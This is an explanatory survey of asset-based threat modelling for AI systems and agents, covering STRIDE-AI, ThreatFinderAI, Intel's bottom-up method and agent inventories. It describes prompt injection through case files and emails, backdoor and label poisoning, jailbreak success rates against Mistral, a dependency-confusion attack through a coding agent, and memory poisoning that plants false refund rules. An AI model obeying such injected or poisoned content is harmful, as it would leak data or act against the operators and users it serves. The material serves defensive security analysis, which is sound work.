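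Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more exactly for training data. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Let *F′* be a second model, trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with any one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if observing *F* reveals the same information about *e* as observing *F′*. In the hospital, someone who used the model should learn no more about a patient whose scan was in the training data than if the hospital had left that scan out. A "nearest neighbour" model, which classifies a new scan by finding the most similar one in its training set, fails this test because the training set is part of the model. The definition resembles differential privacy, but that method allows a small, measurable difference between the two models, and few useful models could meet a standard that allows none.

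### Labelled data, step by step

The hospital's labelled scans show how the steps fit together:

1. Function: labels allow a model to learn from examples. The hospital's labels must record correctly whether each scan shows a tumour.
2. Prerequisites: the labels depend on other assets, including clear scans and a labelling tool that saves what the radiologist enters. This step records the dependencies that ENISA's asset annex leaves out.
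3. Failure modes and effects: labelled data fail if enough items are missing, enough false items get in or enough labels are wrong. The hospital's model might then learn to overlook tumours.
4. Properties and threats: Mauri and Damiani assign authenticity and integrity to labelled data, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. Someone might submit labels in a radiologist's name or change labels that a radiologist has already entered.
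5. Vulnerabilities: the team draws a threat tree, a diagram of the conditions that would make a threat possible. Tampering might require a stolen password, or a tool that lets every user edit finished labels.
6. Controls: the team looks for measures that remove branches from the tree. Undated teaching slides on the method from Khalifa University, where Damiani also works, call this "pruning". If a second radiologist had to approve every change to a label, one stolen password would no longer be enough.

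The fourth step can drop threats identified in the third. Missing items are a failure of labelled data, and Mauri and Damiani say attackers can attack availability by adding so many random examples that the model becomes useless. Yet they assign labelled data neither availability nor confidentiality, although they define confidentiality for training sets. A hospital that followed their table would therefore not consider a leak of its patients' labelled scans.

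Other entries have similar gaps. The entry for inferences lists eavesdropping as the known attack but omits confidentiality from the properties. Mauri and Damiani assign all six properties to deployed models, which doesn't narrow down the threats to consider. A team would do better to use the tables for ideas and check all six threats for every important asset.

### The TOREADOR case

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system from TOREADOR, an EU-funded research project. LIGHT, a large European renewable energy company, wanted to predict equipment failures at its solar power stations. Sensors at each station sent measurements to a data logger, which recorded and digitally signed them to prove where they came from. LIGHT's own platform received the data, removed identifying details where necessary, labelled the training data and passed everything to the TOREADOR platform. A model there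 predicted failures and sent the predictions back to LIGHT, whose staff used them to plan repairs.

The 2021 paper lists nine assets in this system, including raw data, training data, model parameters and predictions. Tampering threatens all nine and spoofing threatens eight, while information disclosure threatens none. Mauri and Damiani do not explain why nobody would want to steal the data or the model, though power readings may be less sensitive than medical scans. The result gives LIGHT little help in choosing where to start, since nearly every asset has the same two threats.

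Mauri and Damiani draw threat trees for the stream of training data, which belongs to the labelled data category. A spoofing attacker would pose as LIGHT to the TOREADOR platform, or as the platform to LIGHT. A tampering attacker could add false records or switch the labels on real ones. The data loggers' signatures block false records, so the expert can delete that branch of the tree. The signatures do not prevent label switching, because LIGHT adds the labels after the loggers have signed the data.

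This is the most useful finding in the case, because a team might easily assume that signed data are safe. It came from knowing the order in which LIGHT signed and labelled its data. The asset's category was a reason to look for tampering, but it was not enough to identify which kind was still possible.

The 2022 paper adds the trained model, which the tables suggest is open to tampering and denial of service. Someone with access to the TOREADOR platform could move the model's calculations from a graphics processor to a slower ordinary processor. This would double the delay, so the predictions would arrive out of date. Mauri and Damiani treat this as tampering, although the damage is to availability.

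Neither paper proposes a set of controls for the system. The 2021 paper's summary offers help with selecting controls, but its conclusion places the subject "outside the scope of this paper". The 2022 paper leaves it to future research, saying that no framework of controls existed specifically for machine-learning models. Both papers do suggest distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter. A ledger might expose a label that someone changed after LIGHT had recorded it, but it would preserve a label that was wrong from the start. The Khalifa University slides suggest more ordinary measures for such a system, including encrypting the sensors' traffic and monitoring the sensor sites.

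### How Mauri and Damiani rank threats

Mauri and Damiani rank threats with DREAD, a scoring method that Microsoft once used alongside STRIDE. An expert grades each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy the attack is to carry out), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker could find the weakness). The threat's score is the average of the five grades.

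| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three count as "medium risk", and the denial-of-service threat to the model has no score. The order is also fragile, because the two threats to training data would tie if another expert rated the damage from spoofing at 7 instead of 5.

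Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD is subjective and recommend it only for quick first assessments. Shostack criticises DREAD for adding numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgement look like a calculation. For example, the Khalifa University slides give the substitution of training data a 3 for damage and describe the potential damage as high, while the 2022 paper gives a very similar threat a 5. Without a defined scale, nobody can tell whether the two assessments disagree.

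As a safeguard, the 2022 paper suggests grading the severity of each failure separately and using that grade as the minimum severity for any threat that could cause it. A hospital could not then rate a threat that might make its model miss tumours as low severity. The published case includes no such grades, so it doesn't show how well this works.

The reasons for the DREAD grades come from details of the system that are not in the asset tables. For instance, spoofing would be easier if LIGHT's staff logged in with only a password, although the TOREADOR platform supported a second login check. Mauri and Damiani also write that a team judging the risk of a failure must consider the system's purpose, its surroundings and what attackers can do, none of which is in the tables.

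### Evidence that the method finds more threats

Neither paper compares STRIDE-AI with plain STRIDE. Mauri and Damiani applied their own method to one system and did not measure how long it took or how many threats it missed, or test whether other people would reach the same results. An engineer using plain STRIDE would probably have listed tampering with the training data too. The list of failure modes may have made switched labels easier to think of, but we cannot tell from this case.

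Researchers could run such a comparison. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students use plain STRIDE and counted the valid threats they found per hour. According to Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, the researchers concluded that STRIDE took a relatively long time and that the students missed threats. STRIDE-AI adds an FMEA to this work. The extra time would be worthwhile if it led teams to miss fewer threats, but nobody appears to have tested this.

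### Objections to the method

The amount of work is a concern. A team that put all 16 sets of questions to all 18 assets would have 288 sets to answer, and Mauri and Damiani want teams to update the analysis as systems and attacks change. TUHH's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a guide from Hamburg University of Technology, warns that even ordinary FMEA can take a lot of effort. Shostack estimated that most people doing threat modelling at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in it in recent years, and they would struggle with a method this long. The published tables reduce the work by suggesting answers for each asset, and a team could start with the few assets that matter most. But according to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, there is no software to help.

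The results also depend heavily on the analyst. The general tables assign authenticity, confidentiality, availability and authorisation to raw data, but in the TOREADOR case the raw data stream has only authenticity and integrity. An expert may have good reasons to depart from the tables, but Mauri and Damiani give none here. Still, the method leaves a written record of such choices, which brainstorming rarely does, so a colleague can notice that confidentiality is missing and ask why.

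A deeper problem is that STRIDE's categories assume that someone breaks a rule about access, and many AI failures don't involve this. Mauri and Damiani place unclear requirements under denial of service, though they know of no direct attack on requirements. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond STRIDE*, used a different safety method and found cases, which STRIDE did not reveal, where an agent does harm through actions it has full permission to take. They also found that requirements derived from STRIDE alone covered only 24% of the technical obligations in the European Union's AI Act, and none of those on transparency or human oversight. The percentage is a little unfair to STRIDE, which Microsoft created for security, not legal compliance. Lee and colleagues also did not test STRIDE-AI itself. FMEA partly addresses the problem because its questions also cover accidents and unintended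 behaviour. A team could keep a failure on its list even when none of the six threats describes it well.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, in *ADMIn* (2024), argue that starting from assets suits developers and vendors better than organisations that buy AI, because a buyer may know little about how the vendor labelled its data or tuned its model. They propose starting from known attacks on data, models and inputs instead. However, when Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried ADMIn at a small company that used a vendor's language models, they found that the attacks on models had limited relevance there. Buyers therefore have much the same difficulty with both approaches, though they can still list the assets they control, such as their own inputs, outputs and access rights.

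### Uses and changes in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, researchers mostly treat STRIDE-AI as an early example to build on. *Graph of Effort* (2025) describes it as an extension of STRIDE for deployed AI systems, and *ASTRIDE* (2025), which presents a threat-modelling platform for agents, cites both papers.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same name for a different method and does not cite Mauri and Damiani. It leaves out FMEA and gives each of the six threats a meaning specific to AI. Spoofing becomes the imitation of a trusted model, tampering becomes poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes persuading a model to ignore its safety training. These meanings are easier to apply to a chatbot but cover less. Stealing a model's weights, for instance, does not fit its version of information disclosure, which concerns recovering training data through queries.

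Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rank threats by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how much skill an attack takes and whether tools for it are publicly available. This gives analysts a clearer basis for their grades than DREAD does, although it leaves out attackers' motives. In a test on a chatbot that read customers' emails, they gave prompt injection a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a critical score of 20. They then cleaned the retrieved text and marked it off from the chatbot's instructions. After that, the success rate of their attacks fell from 80% to 15% and the score fell to 10. The two defences helped in this one system, but the test does not show that the team needed the method to choose them. They also acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement.

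Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues included both of Mauri and Damiani's papers in a review of threat-modelling methods, but classed them as suited to older kinds of machine learning and did not try them out. They did try a similar method, the AI-as-a-Service framework, which also groups assets and lists STRIDE threats for each group. They applied it to a company's system that used language models to turn customers' emails into market reports. The framework identified data leaks and poisoning as threats to all four processes that used these models, but missed prompt injection in every one. ThreatFinderAI, another method that starts from assets, includes prompts in its list of assets and identified prompt injection in all four processes.

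## ThreatFinderAI and its test on users

ThreatFinderAI, a free web tool from the University of Zurich, automates much of the work that an analyst using STRIDE-AI does with a set of tables. It is also one of the few asset-based methods that researchers have tested on other people. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, a test with seven participants and a case study at a law firm. The test comes from a bachelor's thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023), which gives details that the later paper leaves out.

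### From a drawing to a list of threats

A user first names the system's purpose, its key asset and the security property that matters most. The user then draws the system in diagrams.net, a common drawing program built into the tool. The tool provides the usual arrows and boundaries, plus 72 symbols, one for each asset in ENISA's 2020 list. Users can name each symbol themselves, so they can add a prompt as a piece of data even though ENISA's list has no entry for prompts.

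The tool reads the labels and looks up threats in one of three collections: ENISA's list, the AI Exchange (a guide from the software security foundation OWASP) or ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US organisation MITRE). The user filters the results by asset, lifecycle stage or security property and adds the relevant threats to the threat model. The tool then lists controls that suit the type of asset and the stage. Users who need to discuss risk with managers can also estimate the losses that might remain.

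The 2023 version of the tool, which used only ENISA's lists, found the category of each labelled asset and showed every threat that ENISA lists as affecting that category. It therefore always showed the same threats for two assets in the same category. It also had the same gaps as ENISA's lists, so a user who labelled only the training data would not have seen data poisoning.

### A law firm's letters

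The law firm in the case study writes objection letters for its customers. An adviser studies the case, and an assistant fills in a template. The firm wanted to know whether a language model could do the assistant's part safely.

An expert from the firm chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the key property. Errors in the letters mattered less because an adviser would check them, and staff could still write letters by hand if the system failed. A cloud specialist then drew the system, which connected the firm's customer database to another company's language model and to case files from a third party. The tool picked out ten assets, and the focus on confidentiality reduced these to four. For the customer data, it listed six threats from OWASP's guide. The specialist removed those that arise only during development, which left three:

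- The system might send personal data to the model's provider in a prompt.
- The model might put sensitive or copyrighted text in a letter.
- Someone might copy the customer database.

The firm already faced the third threat, so the team concentrated on the other two. The suggested controls included removing personal details from prompts, encrypting the connection, monitoring the model's output and having a person review each letter.

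This was a useful result for a specialist who did not know OWASP's guide. But the choice of which threats to keep depended on facts about the firm, such as the adviser's check on every letter. Filtering so early can also exclude relevant threats. Prompt injection is not among the three, although instructions hidden in a case file might make the model reveal a customer's details. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did find prompt injection when they applied the tool to another company's system, so the filters may explain the omission.

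### Putting a price on the remaining risk

Controls can fail, so the last step estimates the residual risk in money. For each kind of loss, an expert gives a range for the cost of one incident, a range for the number of incidents, and a level of confidence in each range. The tool turns the first range into a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. It turns the second into a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting independent events. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values from both distributions, in this case 100,000 times. In the usual form of this calculation, the total loss in each run is

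*L* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ

where *n* is the number of incidents drawn for that run and each *X* is the cost of one incident. The tool reports an optimistic figure (a fifth of the runs are lower), an expected figure (the median) and a pessimistic figure (a fifth of the runs are higher). The law firm's estimates covered ten years, and the amounts are in Swiss francs.

| Scenario | Incidents | Cost of each | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
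|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Loss of customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute over copyright | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

The results look too high for these inputs. Five incidents at 500,000 francs each would cost 2.5 million, yet a fifth of the simulated runs for lost customers came out above 2.67 million. An average of 2.5 incidents at about 250,000 francs each would total around 630,000, roughly a third of the published median. The experts were only 90% or 95% confident in their ranges, so values could fall outside them, but that is not enough to explain the gap. Von der Assen and colleagues also call the results annual, which would widen the gap further. A firm should check the calculation before using the figures in a budget.

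The order of the three scenarios is more reliable, because the rough calculation also puts lost customers first and fines last. It led to a practical suggestion to let customers choose between a cheaper service that uses the model and a more expensive one that does not. But the order came entirely from the experts' estimates, not from the asset labels.

Those estimates were largely guesswork. In *ThreatFinderAI*, von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a customer-care chatbot inspired by one at Switzerland's largest telecoms company. They estimate that a data protection breach would cost 10,000 to 100,000 dollars, almost the same range as for the law firm, though two such different businesses would probably face different losses.

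### Seven participants and 44 threats

The user test was about AISym4MED, a planned platform for sharing health data and training models on them. Four experts (two in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science) had studied its design and listed 44 threats, including some repeats. The threats ranged from poisoned training and biased synthetic data to stolen passwords and deleted logs.

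The participants watched a tutorial, read a description of the platform and added asset labels to a finished diagram of it. They then chose which security properties to protect and uploaded the result. They did not draw the system, choose controls or estimate losses.

| Participant's field | Knowledge of AI | All 44 threats found? | Entries shown | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data science | Practical | Yes | 1,668 | 55 |
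| 2. Data science | Practical | Yes | 901 | 70 |
| 3. Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 296 | 85 |
| 4. Software systems | Theoretical | No | Not published | 52.5 |
| 5. Information systems | Little or none | No | Not published | 52.5 |
| 6. Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 1,232 | 75 |
| 7. Law | Little or none | No | Not published | 45 |

Von der Assen and colleagues write that none of the seven participants reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, but Sharif writes that the third had professional experience in IT security. Neither publication gives the number of threats the three unsuccessful participants found.

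Finding all 44 threats was easier than it sounds. According to Sharif, the tool's database of 96 threats already contained every threat on the experts' list. The tool looked up threats by category, so anyone who placed one label from each of the six categories anywhere on the drawing and set no filters would have seen the whole database. Sharif deliberately did not tell the participants this. The lawyer missed some threats by leaving out actors, and the fifth participant by leaving out actors, data and artefacts. The fourth used all six categories but did not select confidentiality, so the filter hid some threats. The test therefore mostly measured whether people used every category and chose suitable filters.

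Even the successes are slightly doubtful. The experts' list includes denial of service and an unavailable database, but participants 2 and 6 did not select availability, so it is unclear how these threats passed the filter.

The successful participants also received many entries beyond the experts' threats. The shortest list had almost seven entries for each expert threat, and the longest came from someone who had used every label in the library. Since the database holds only 96 threats, most of the entries must be repeats under different assets. Sharif calls the surplus "noise" and suggests splitting the six categories into smaller ones, so that each label brings up fewer threats. Some of the surplus may be real threats that the experts missed. The test did not cover the harder part of an analyst's job, which is deciding which threats apply.

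Participants gave the tool an average score of 62 out of 100 on a standard ten-statement usability questionnaire, a D on the grading scale that Sharif uses. Sharif argues that the tool deserves better, because some of the low scorers gave inconsistent answers or made little effort. Leaving out the lawyer would raise the average to 65. However, a usability test most needs to include the people who struggle, especially as von der Assen and colleagues hope that the tool will help people without security training. The main difficulty was labelling, since several participants did not know how many labels to put on each part of the drawing.

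A test this small can show that beginners are able to operate the tool, but not that it helped them, because nobody did the same task without it. A second group that had only read ENISA's list would have seen the same 96 threats. The experts could also have been wrong. If all four had overlooked the threat that later did the most damage, a participant who overlooked it too would still have had a perfect result for agreeing with them.

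### Other ways to check a threat model

One alternative is to use a system whose weaknesses are already known. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared two tools on two practice applications that contain 70 deliberate vulnerabilities. One was Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram, and the other was their own ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model. ThreMoLIA's best result, which combined two runs for one of the applications, covered 65 of the vulnerabilities, against 39 for Microsoft's tool. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in a bank's AI customer support.

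This is a more reliable measure than an expert's list, because the vulnerabilities are known to exist. But Adamov and colleagues did not penalise tools for listing extra threats, so a tool that showed its whole database might also score well. Developers planted these vulnerabilities for training, so the score does not show which ones real attackers would use.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues instead checked ThreatFinderAI against OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant to their company's system. The tool covered four: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning and excessive use of computing power. It missed supply-chain risks, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of the operator's instructions, misinformation, and models with too much freedom to act. Seven of the company's developers, who had read a report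 of the results but had not used the tool, rated it above the two other methods on every question. One said that the team on its own would not have noticed data leaking through cloud services.

### A shorter asset list for language models

Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, draws on 45 sources to build an asset list for language models. It has two halves:

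- The seven business assets are what the owner values: training data, input data, model parameters, intellectual property, the development process, the temporary data that a running model produces, and embeddings (text that the system has converted into numbers).
- The seven system assets are the components that support them: the model, its input interface, the hardware, the software, the IT infrastructure, the processing system that these last three make up, and the training system.

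Karagjaur matches 24 kinds of attack to these assets and lists controls for each. It separates what a threat harms from what it passes through, which ENISA's "affected assets" mix together. The list also includes the live inputs that ENISA left out, but it has no entry for people, so a team using it could easily overlook a bribed engineer.

To validate the list, Karagjaur compared the system assets with the published parts of Mistral Small 3.1, a language model from the French company Mistral. Each asset scored 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Six of the seven matched fully. The training system scored 0.5, because Mistral had published tools for adjusting the model but no description of how it originally trained the model. The "completeness" score was therefore 6.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.93.

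The score's name is misleading because it measures how many entries on the list have a counterpart in the real system, so a component missing from the list would not lower it. Karagjaur also treats threats to the training system as inapplicable because of the partial match. But Mistral must have trained the model, and someone could have tampered with that process whether or not the company described it.

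Karagjaur had judged from Mistral's documentation that jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety limits, were less of a threat because official countermeasures existed. A second, more informative check in the thesis tested this judgement with 73 jailbreak prompts. Of these, 57 (78%) produced harmful output without Mistral's optional safety instruction, and 51 (70%) still did with it. The test did not include Mistral's separate moderation service, and the model is now old. Even so, a team that had lowered the priority of jailbreaks because the documentation described countermeasures would have made a mistake.

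### Working from a diagram alone

Early in a project, a team may have little more than a data-flow diagram, the kind STRIDE starts from. *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025), a master's thesis from Zurich, extends ThreatFinderAI to work from such a diagram without further documents. The new version searches OWASP's guide for the threats whose descriptions most resemble the assets in the diagram. A language model then explains how each threat could arise in that system and ranks them by importance.

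To test the search, Wäspi asked a security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist to pick the four most relevant threats to each of two invented systems. They picked nine different threats for an app that predicted patients' health problems, and all four agreed on only one, an attack that recovers information about the training data. They agreed more about a bank's anomaly detection system. Their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on a few experts, including the one with 44 threats.

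Wäspi counted the four most popular choices for each system as the right answers. With the best settings, the tool included all four in a list of only five threats for the health app and seven for the bank, far shorter than lists of several hundred entries. But Wäspi tried 17 settings on each system, and a different one was best for each, so the tool might do worse on a third system.

Wäspi did not evaluate the ranking. In an early trial, the language model examined each threat separately, which would have reduced errors in the descriptions, but its rankings became unreliable because it could not compare the threats.

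Two other studies compare language models with people more directly. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tests three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some that were not on the reference list, but their threat models were less deep and reliable than experts'. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the risk ratings of five models with those of human experts. The models gave lower ratings on average, but tended to rate a risk higher when the experts did, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.82. Newer models may well do better at both tasks. Neither study tested how much an asset list contributes, which would require giving the list to only some of the people and models.

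## Listing the assets of AI agents

An AI agent that can send messages or spend money has more assets for an attacker to target than a model that only answers questions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), agents add tools, a memory, login details for outside systems, files, and channels to other agents. An agent can combine these assets, which multiplies the opportunities for attack. A tool that reads files is harmless on its own, as is one that sends email, but an agent with both can send a company's files to a stranger. A team that listed the two tools separately might rate each as safe and miss this risk.

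In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), all of Intel, argue that teams should start from assets when analysing agents.

### Analysing each product once

Many frameworks for AI security start from known attacks. A team takes an attack from a catalogue such as ATLAS, breaks it into steps and looks for a weakness in its own product that would allow each step. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give three reasons why this becomes unmanageable:

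- Different organisations may collect an AI system's data, train it, test it and run it, each on its own computers. The team has to look for weaknesses in all of these places.
- Weaknesses can combine, so a flaw that looks minor in one place may be serious together with a flaw somewhere else.
- Most developers build on datasets and models from other companies, and cannot see how those companies made them.

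The team also has to go through the product again for each attack. A company with ten products and a list of 50 attacks would need 500 analyses. Under the "bottom-up" method that the Intel researchers propose, it would analyse each product and each attack once, for a total of 60 analyses, and then compare the two sets of results. Each product analysis would take longer because it must cover every asset, not just the parts that one attack touches. But agents change whenever someone connects a new tool, and the team would then have one analysis to update instead of 50.

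### Eight types of asset and nine kinds of access

| Asset type | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Users' requests, earlier conversation, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), retrieved text, descriptions and results of tools |
| Outputs | Answers, error messages, requests to tools |
| Output details | Confidence scores, explanations |
| Datasets | Training and test data, document collections that the system searches |
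| Model parameters | Weights, and temporary values that the model calculates as it runs |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Standards for judging the data or the model |
| Validation or monitoring results | Error reports, signs that the model's behaviour is changing |
| Hyper-parameters | Settings for the model's design, data processing and training |

The list covers live systems better than ENISA's does because it gives inputs and outputs their own types. It leaves out people and most ordinary software, so a company would have to cover these in its existing security analysis, which the method is meant to extend.

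Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also replace confidentiality, integrity and availability with nine "capabilities" that an attacker might have over an asset:

- Four concern reading. An attacker may be able to inspect the whole asset, inspect part of it, infer something about it from the system's behaviour, or only observe when the system uses it.
- Four concern changing. An attacker may be able to make any change, make limited changes, influence the asset by way of a related one, or contribute to it, which means adding something without being able to read the rest.
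- The last is withholding the asset from the people who need it.

"Contribute" is the most useful of these for agents. Someone who emails an agent can add text to its input without seeing the operator's instructions or anyone else's messages. If the table recorded only "loss of integrity", the team could not see from it that this attacker needs no password.

An attacker who controls one asset usually has weaker control over others. For example, someone who can rewrite a tool's description controls part of the prompt, because the system adds that description to the user's request. Similarly, someone who can rewrite training data can influence the finished model.

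This is how the method connects a weakness in shared infrastructure to harm in a particular product. A hardware specialist might discover that a fault lets an attacker briefly change a model's weights while it runs. Even a specialist who knows nothing about attacks on AI can record the finding in these standard terms. An AI security colleague can then recognise that the fault would let someone make the model misjudge an input.

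### Matching weaknesses to attacks

The team first lists the assets at each lifecycle stage and what an attacker could do to them by exploiting each weakness. For a borrowed model or dataset, it also writes down what it assumes an attacker could have done before the asset arrived, and why. The team might trust a model more if its producer has a good reputation, if records show where the model came from, or if many researchers have studied it.

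The team then describes each known attack by the minimum access it requires. An attack is "in scope" if the product's weaknesses and assumptions together meet every requirement.

The main worked example is a backdoor in an image classifier that blocks extremist adverts. The attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the adverts that the live system checks. An attacker who has planted the backdoor but cannot buy advertising space cannot use it. ENISA's entry for the backdoor in the surveillance camera covered only the data, so the Intel method is more complete here.

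Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe several ways to meet the training-data requirement. An attacker could alter a public dataset, tamper with stored data, or corrupt a software library that modifies images just before training. They could also submit innocent-looking adverts and wait for the company to collect them for retraining, which requires no break-in. Instead of blocking every route, the defender could use a second model to check the classifier's answers, which might be cheaper than retraining the classifier.

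The published procedure classifies each attack only as "in scope" or "out of scope". An attack that requires tampering with a chip and one that requires sending an email could both be in scope, and the team would still have to decide which to deal with first. The procedure also pools every capability it finds, so it could count an attack as possible even if it needs two capabilities, one that only an employee has and another that only an outsider has. The researchers advise teams to consider different attackers separately, which would prevent this error if teams remember to do it.

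### Two applications

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to a system that answers questions using a company's own documents. They conclude that its document store is well protected, but that carefully worded prompts might get past the filter that checks requests and answers. They therefore recommend concentrating on the filter.

The other example is an agent that writes, builds and corrects programs in Rust. The company keeps some of its software packages in a private store, and an attacker publishes a harmful package in a public store under the same name as one of them. When asked to use the company's package, the agent fails to specify the private store, so the build tool may fetch and run the harmful package. The attack works because the agent can both edit the list of packages and start a build. The suggested defences include requiring a person to approve changes to that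 list and forcing the build tool to use the private store.

The example is convincing, but it does not follow the method closely. Its assets include the agent's execution environment and login details, which fit none of the eight types. The researchers also describe access in terms of reading, writing and executing, but none of the nine capabilities corresponds to executing. This omission matters because the ability to make something happen is often what an attacker most wants from an agent.

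They also list write access to the project's files as a requirement, but in their scenario the attacker only persuades the agent to edit those files, which counts as "influence" under their definitions. A team looking for people with write access would overlook everyone who can only send the agent a request.

The researchers have written a program that automates the matching, but they report no test of it. They also do not compare the method with one that starts from attacks, so only their argument supports the claim that it saves work.

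### The assets that agents add

Other researchers have since listed agents' assets more directly. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) presents a security layer that protects an agent's hidden instructions, ability to use tools, local settings, secrets such as passwords, and audit records. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) covers agents that run computer systems. Its list of assets includes those systems, login details, confidential data that the agents' tools can access, the agents' memory, and the audit trail. Both lists include login details and audit records, which ordinary security teams already know how to protect.

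ENISA's six categories can hold most of these assets, though some only awkwardly:

| Asset | Nearest ENISA category | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Artefacts | Partly. They resemble policies, but editing one immediately changes what the agent does |
| Memory | Data | Poorly. The agent writes it during operation and acts on it later |
| Retrieved documents | Data | Partly. They are also a route for prompt injection |
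| Tool definitions | Environment/tools | Poorly. The tool is software, but its definition is text that the model reads |
| Credentials and permissions | Artefacts | Partly. Access control lists are there, but they do not show what an agent can do by combining permissions |
| Logs | Data | Well, once the team adds an entry for them |
| Links to other agents | Actors or environment/tools | No. The agent at the other end makes choices like a person but is software |

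ENISA puts retrieved documents and tool definitions in different categories, although an attacker can use either for prompt injection. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues classify both as inputs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, similarly groups together prompts, retrieved documents and the contents of the screen. Grouping inputs together is more helpful for finding threats, while ENISA's categories are better for finding the person responsible, since one employee may manage the documents and another the tools.

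Credentials and permissions need separate entries in the inventory. A credential, such as a password or digital key, proves who the agent is, while a permission determines what the agent may do. A company can replace a stolen credential, but this does not help if the agent had too many permissions from the start. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) argues that excessive permissions are the fundamental problem, because companies give agents more authority than their tasks require and often cannot reduce it without stopping the agent from working. The inventory should therefore record what each tool permits. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), for instance, distinguishes between reading and writing, and between access to one user's files and to the whole system.

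Logs matter more for agents than for most software, because investigators may need them to find out why an agent acted. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, warns that attackers may try to tamper with the logs to hide what they did. A log is also weak evidence of what an agent did if the agent has permission to edit it.

When one agent's output becomes another's input, an attacker who influences the first can also affect what the second reads. A company that lists its own agents but not their links to other agents would miss this route, especially if the other agent belongs to a supplier.

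### When an agent changes during operation

The older classifications divide the lifecycle into stages as if a system's main assets were finished before deployment. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues largely do the same. In their summary, a deployed model's weights are read-only and the training data are absent, which limits how far tampering can spread. Treating the assets as finished is reasonable for a hospital model that changes only when engineers retrain it, but not for an agent with a memory.

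The attacker in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) is an ordinary user who can only send messages through the normal interface and tries to make the agent save false records that affect its answers to other people. The effect resembles data poisoning, but it happens during operation and does not change the model's weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that handles complaints, reads a malicious attachment and stores the "fact" that staff approve certain refunds without review. The false rule then affects every later complaint of that kind.

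How long the damage from a corrupted memory lasts depends on the type of memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four types: the current conversation, notes kept for one session, a long-term store, and learned habits of using tools. A false statement in the current conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent copies it elsewhere, but one in the long-term store may remain for months. Learned habits are particularly hard to classify because they are stored like data but shape behaviour much as a model's training does.

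Permissions can change even faster. An employee might connect an email agent to the company's accounts in a minute, and the agent can then make a payment in response to a stranger's email. A company that reviews security only at the start of each stage would not review the agent again, because nobody has trained or deployed anything.

A company should review an agent's security whenever someone adds a tool, a permission or a source of memories. Its inventory should also record who can change each asset during operation and how long the change lasts. Lifecycle stages are still useful at the end of an agent's life, when someone has to delete its memories and cancel its credentials. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends credentials that work only for a single task and expire soon afterwards, which would leave fewer to cancel.

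### MAESTRO's seven layers

The main alternative starts from an agent's architecture. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has since adopted. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | Someone steals the model by querying it |
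| 2. Data operations | Databases, stored documents and their retrieval | Someone alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
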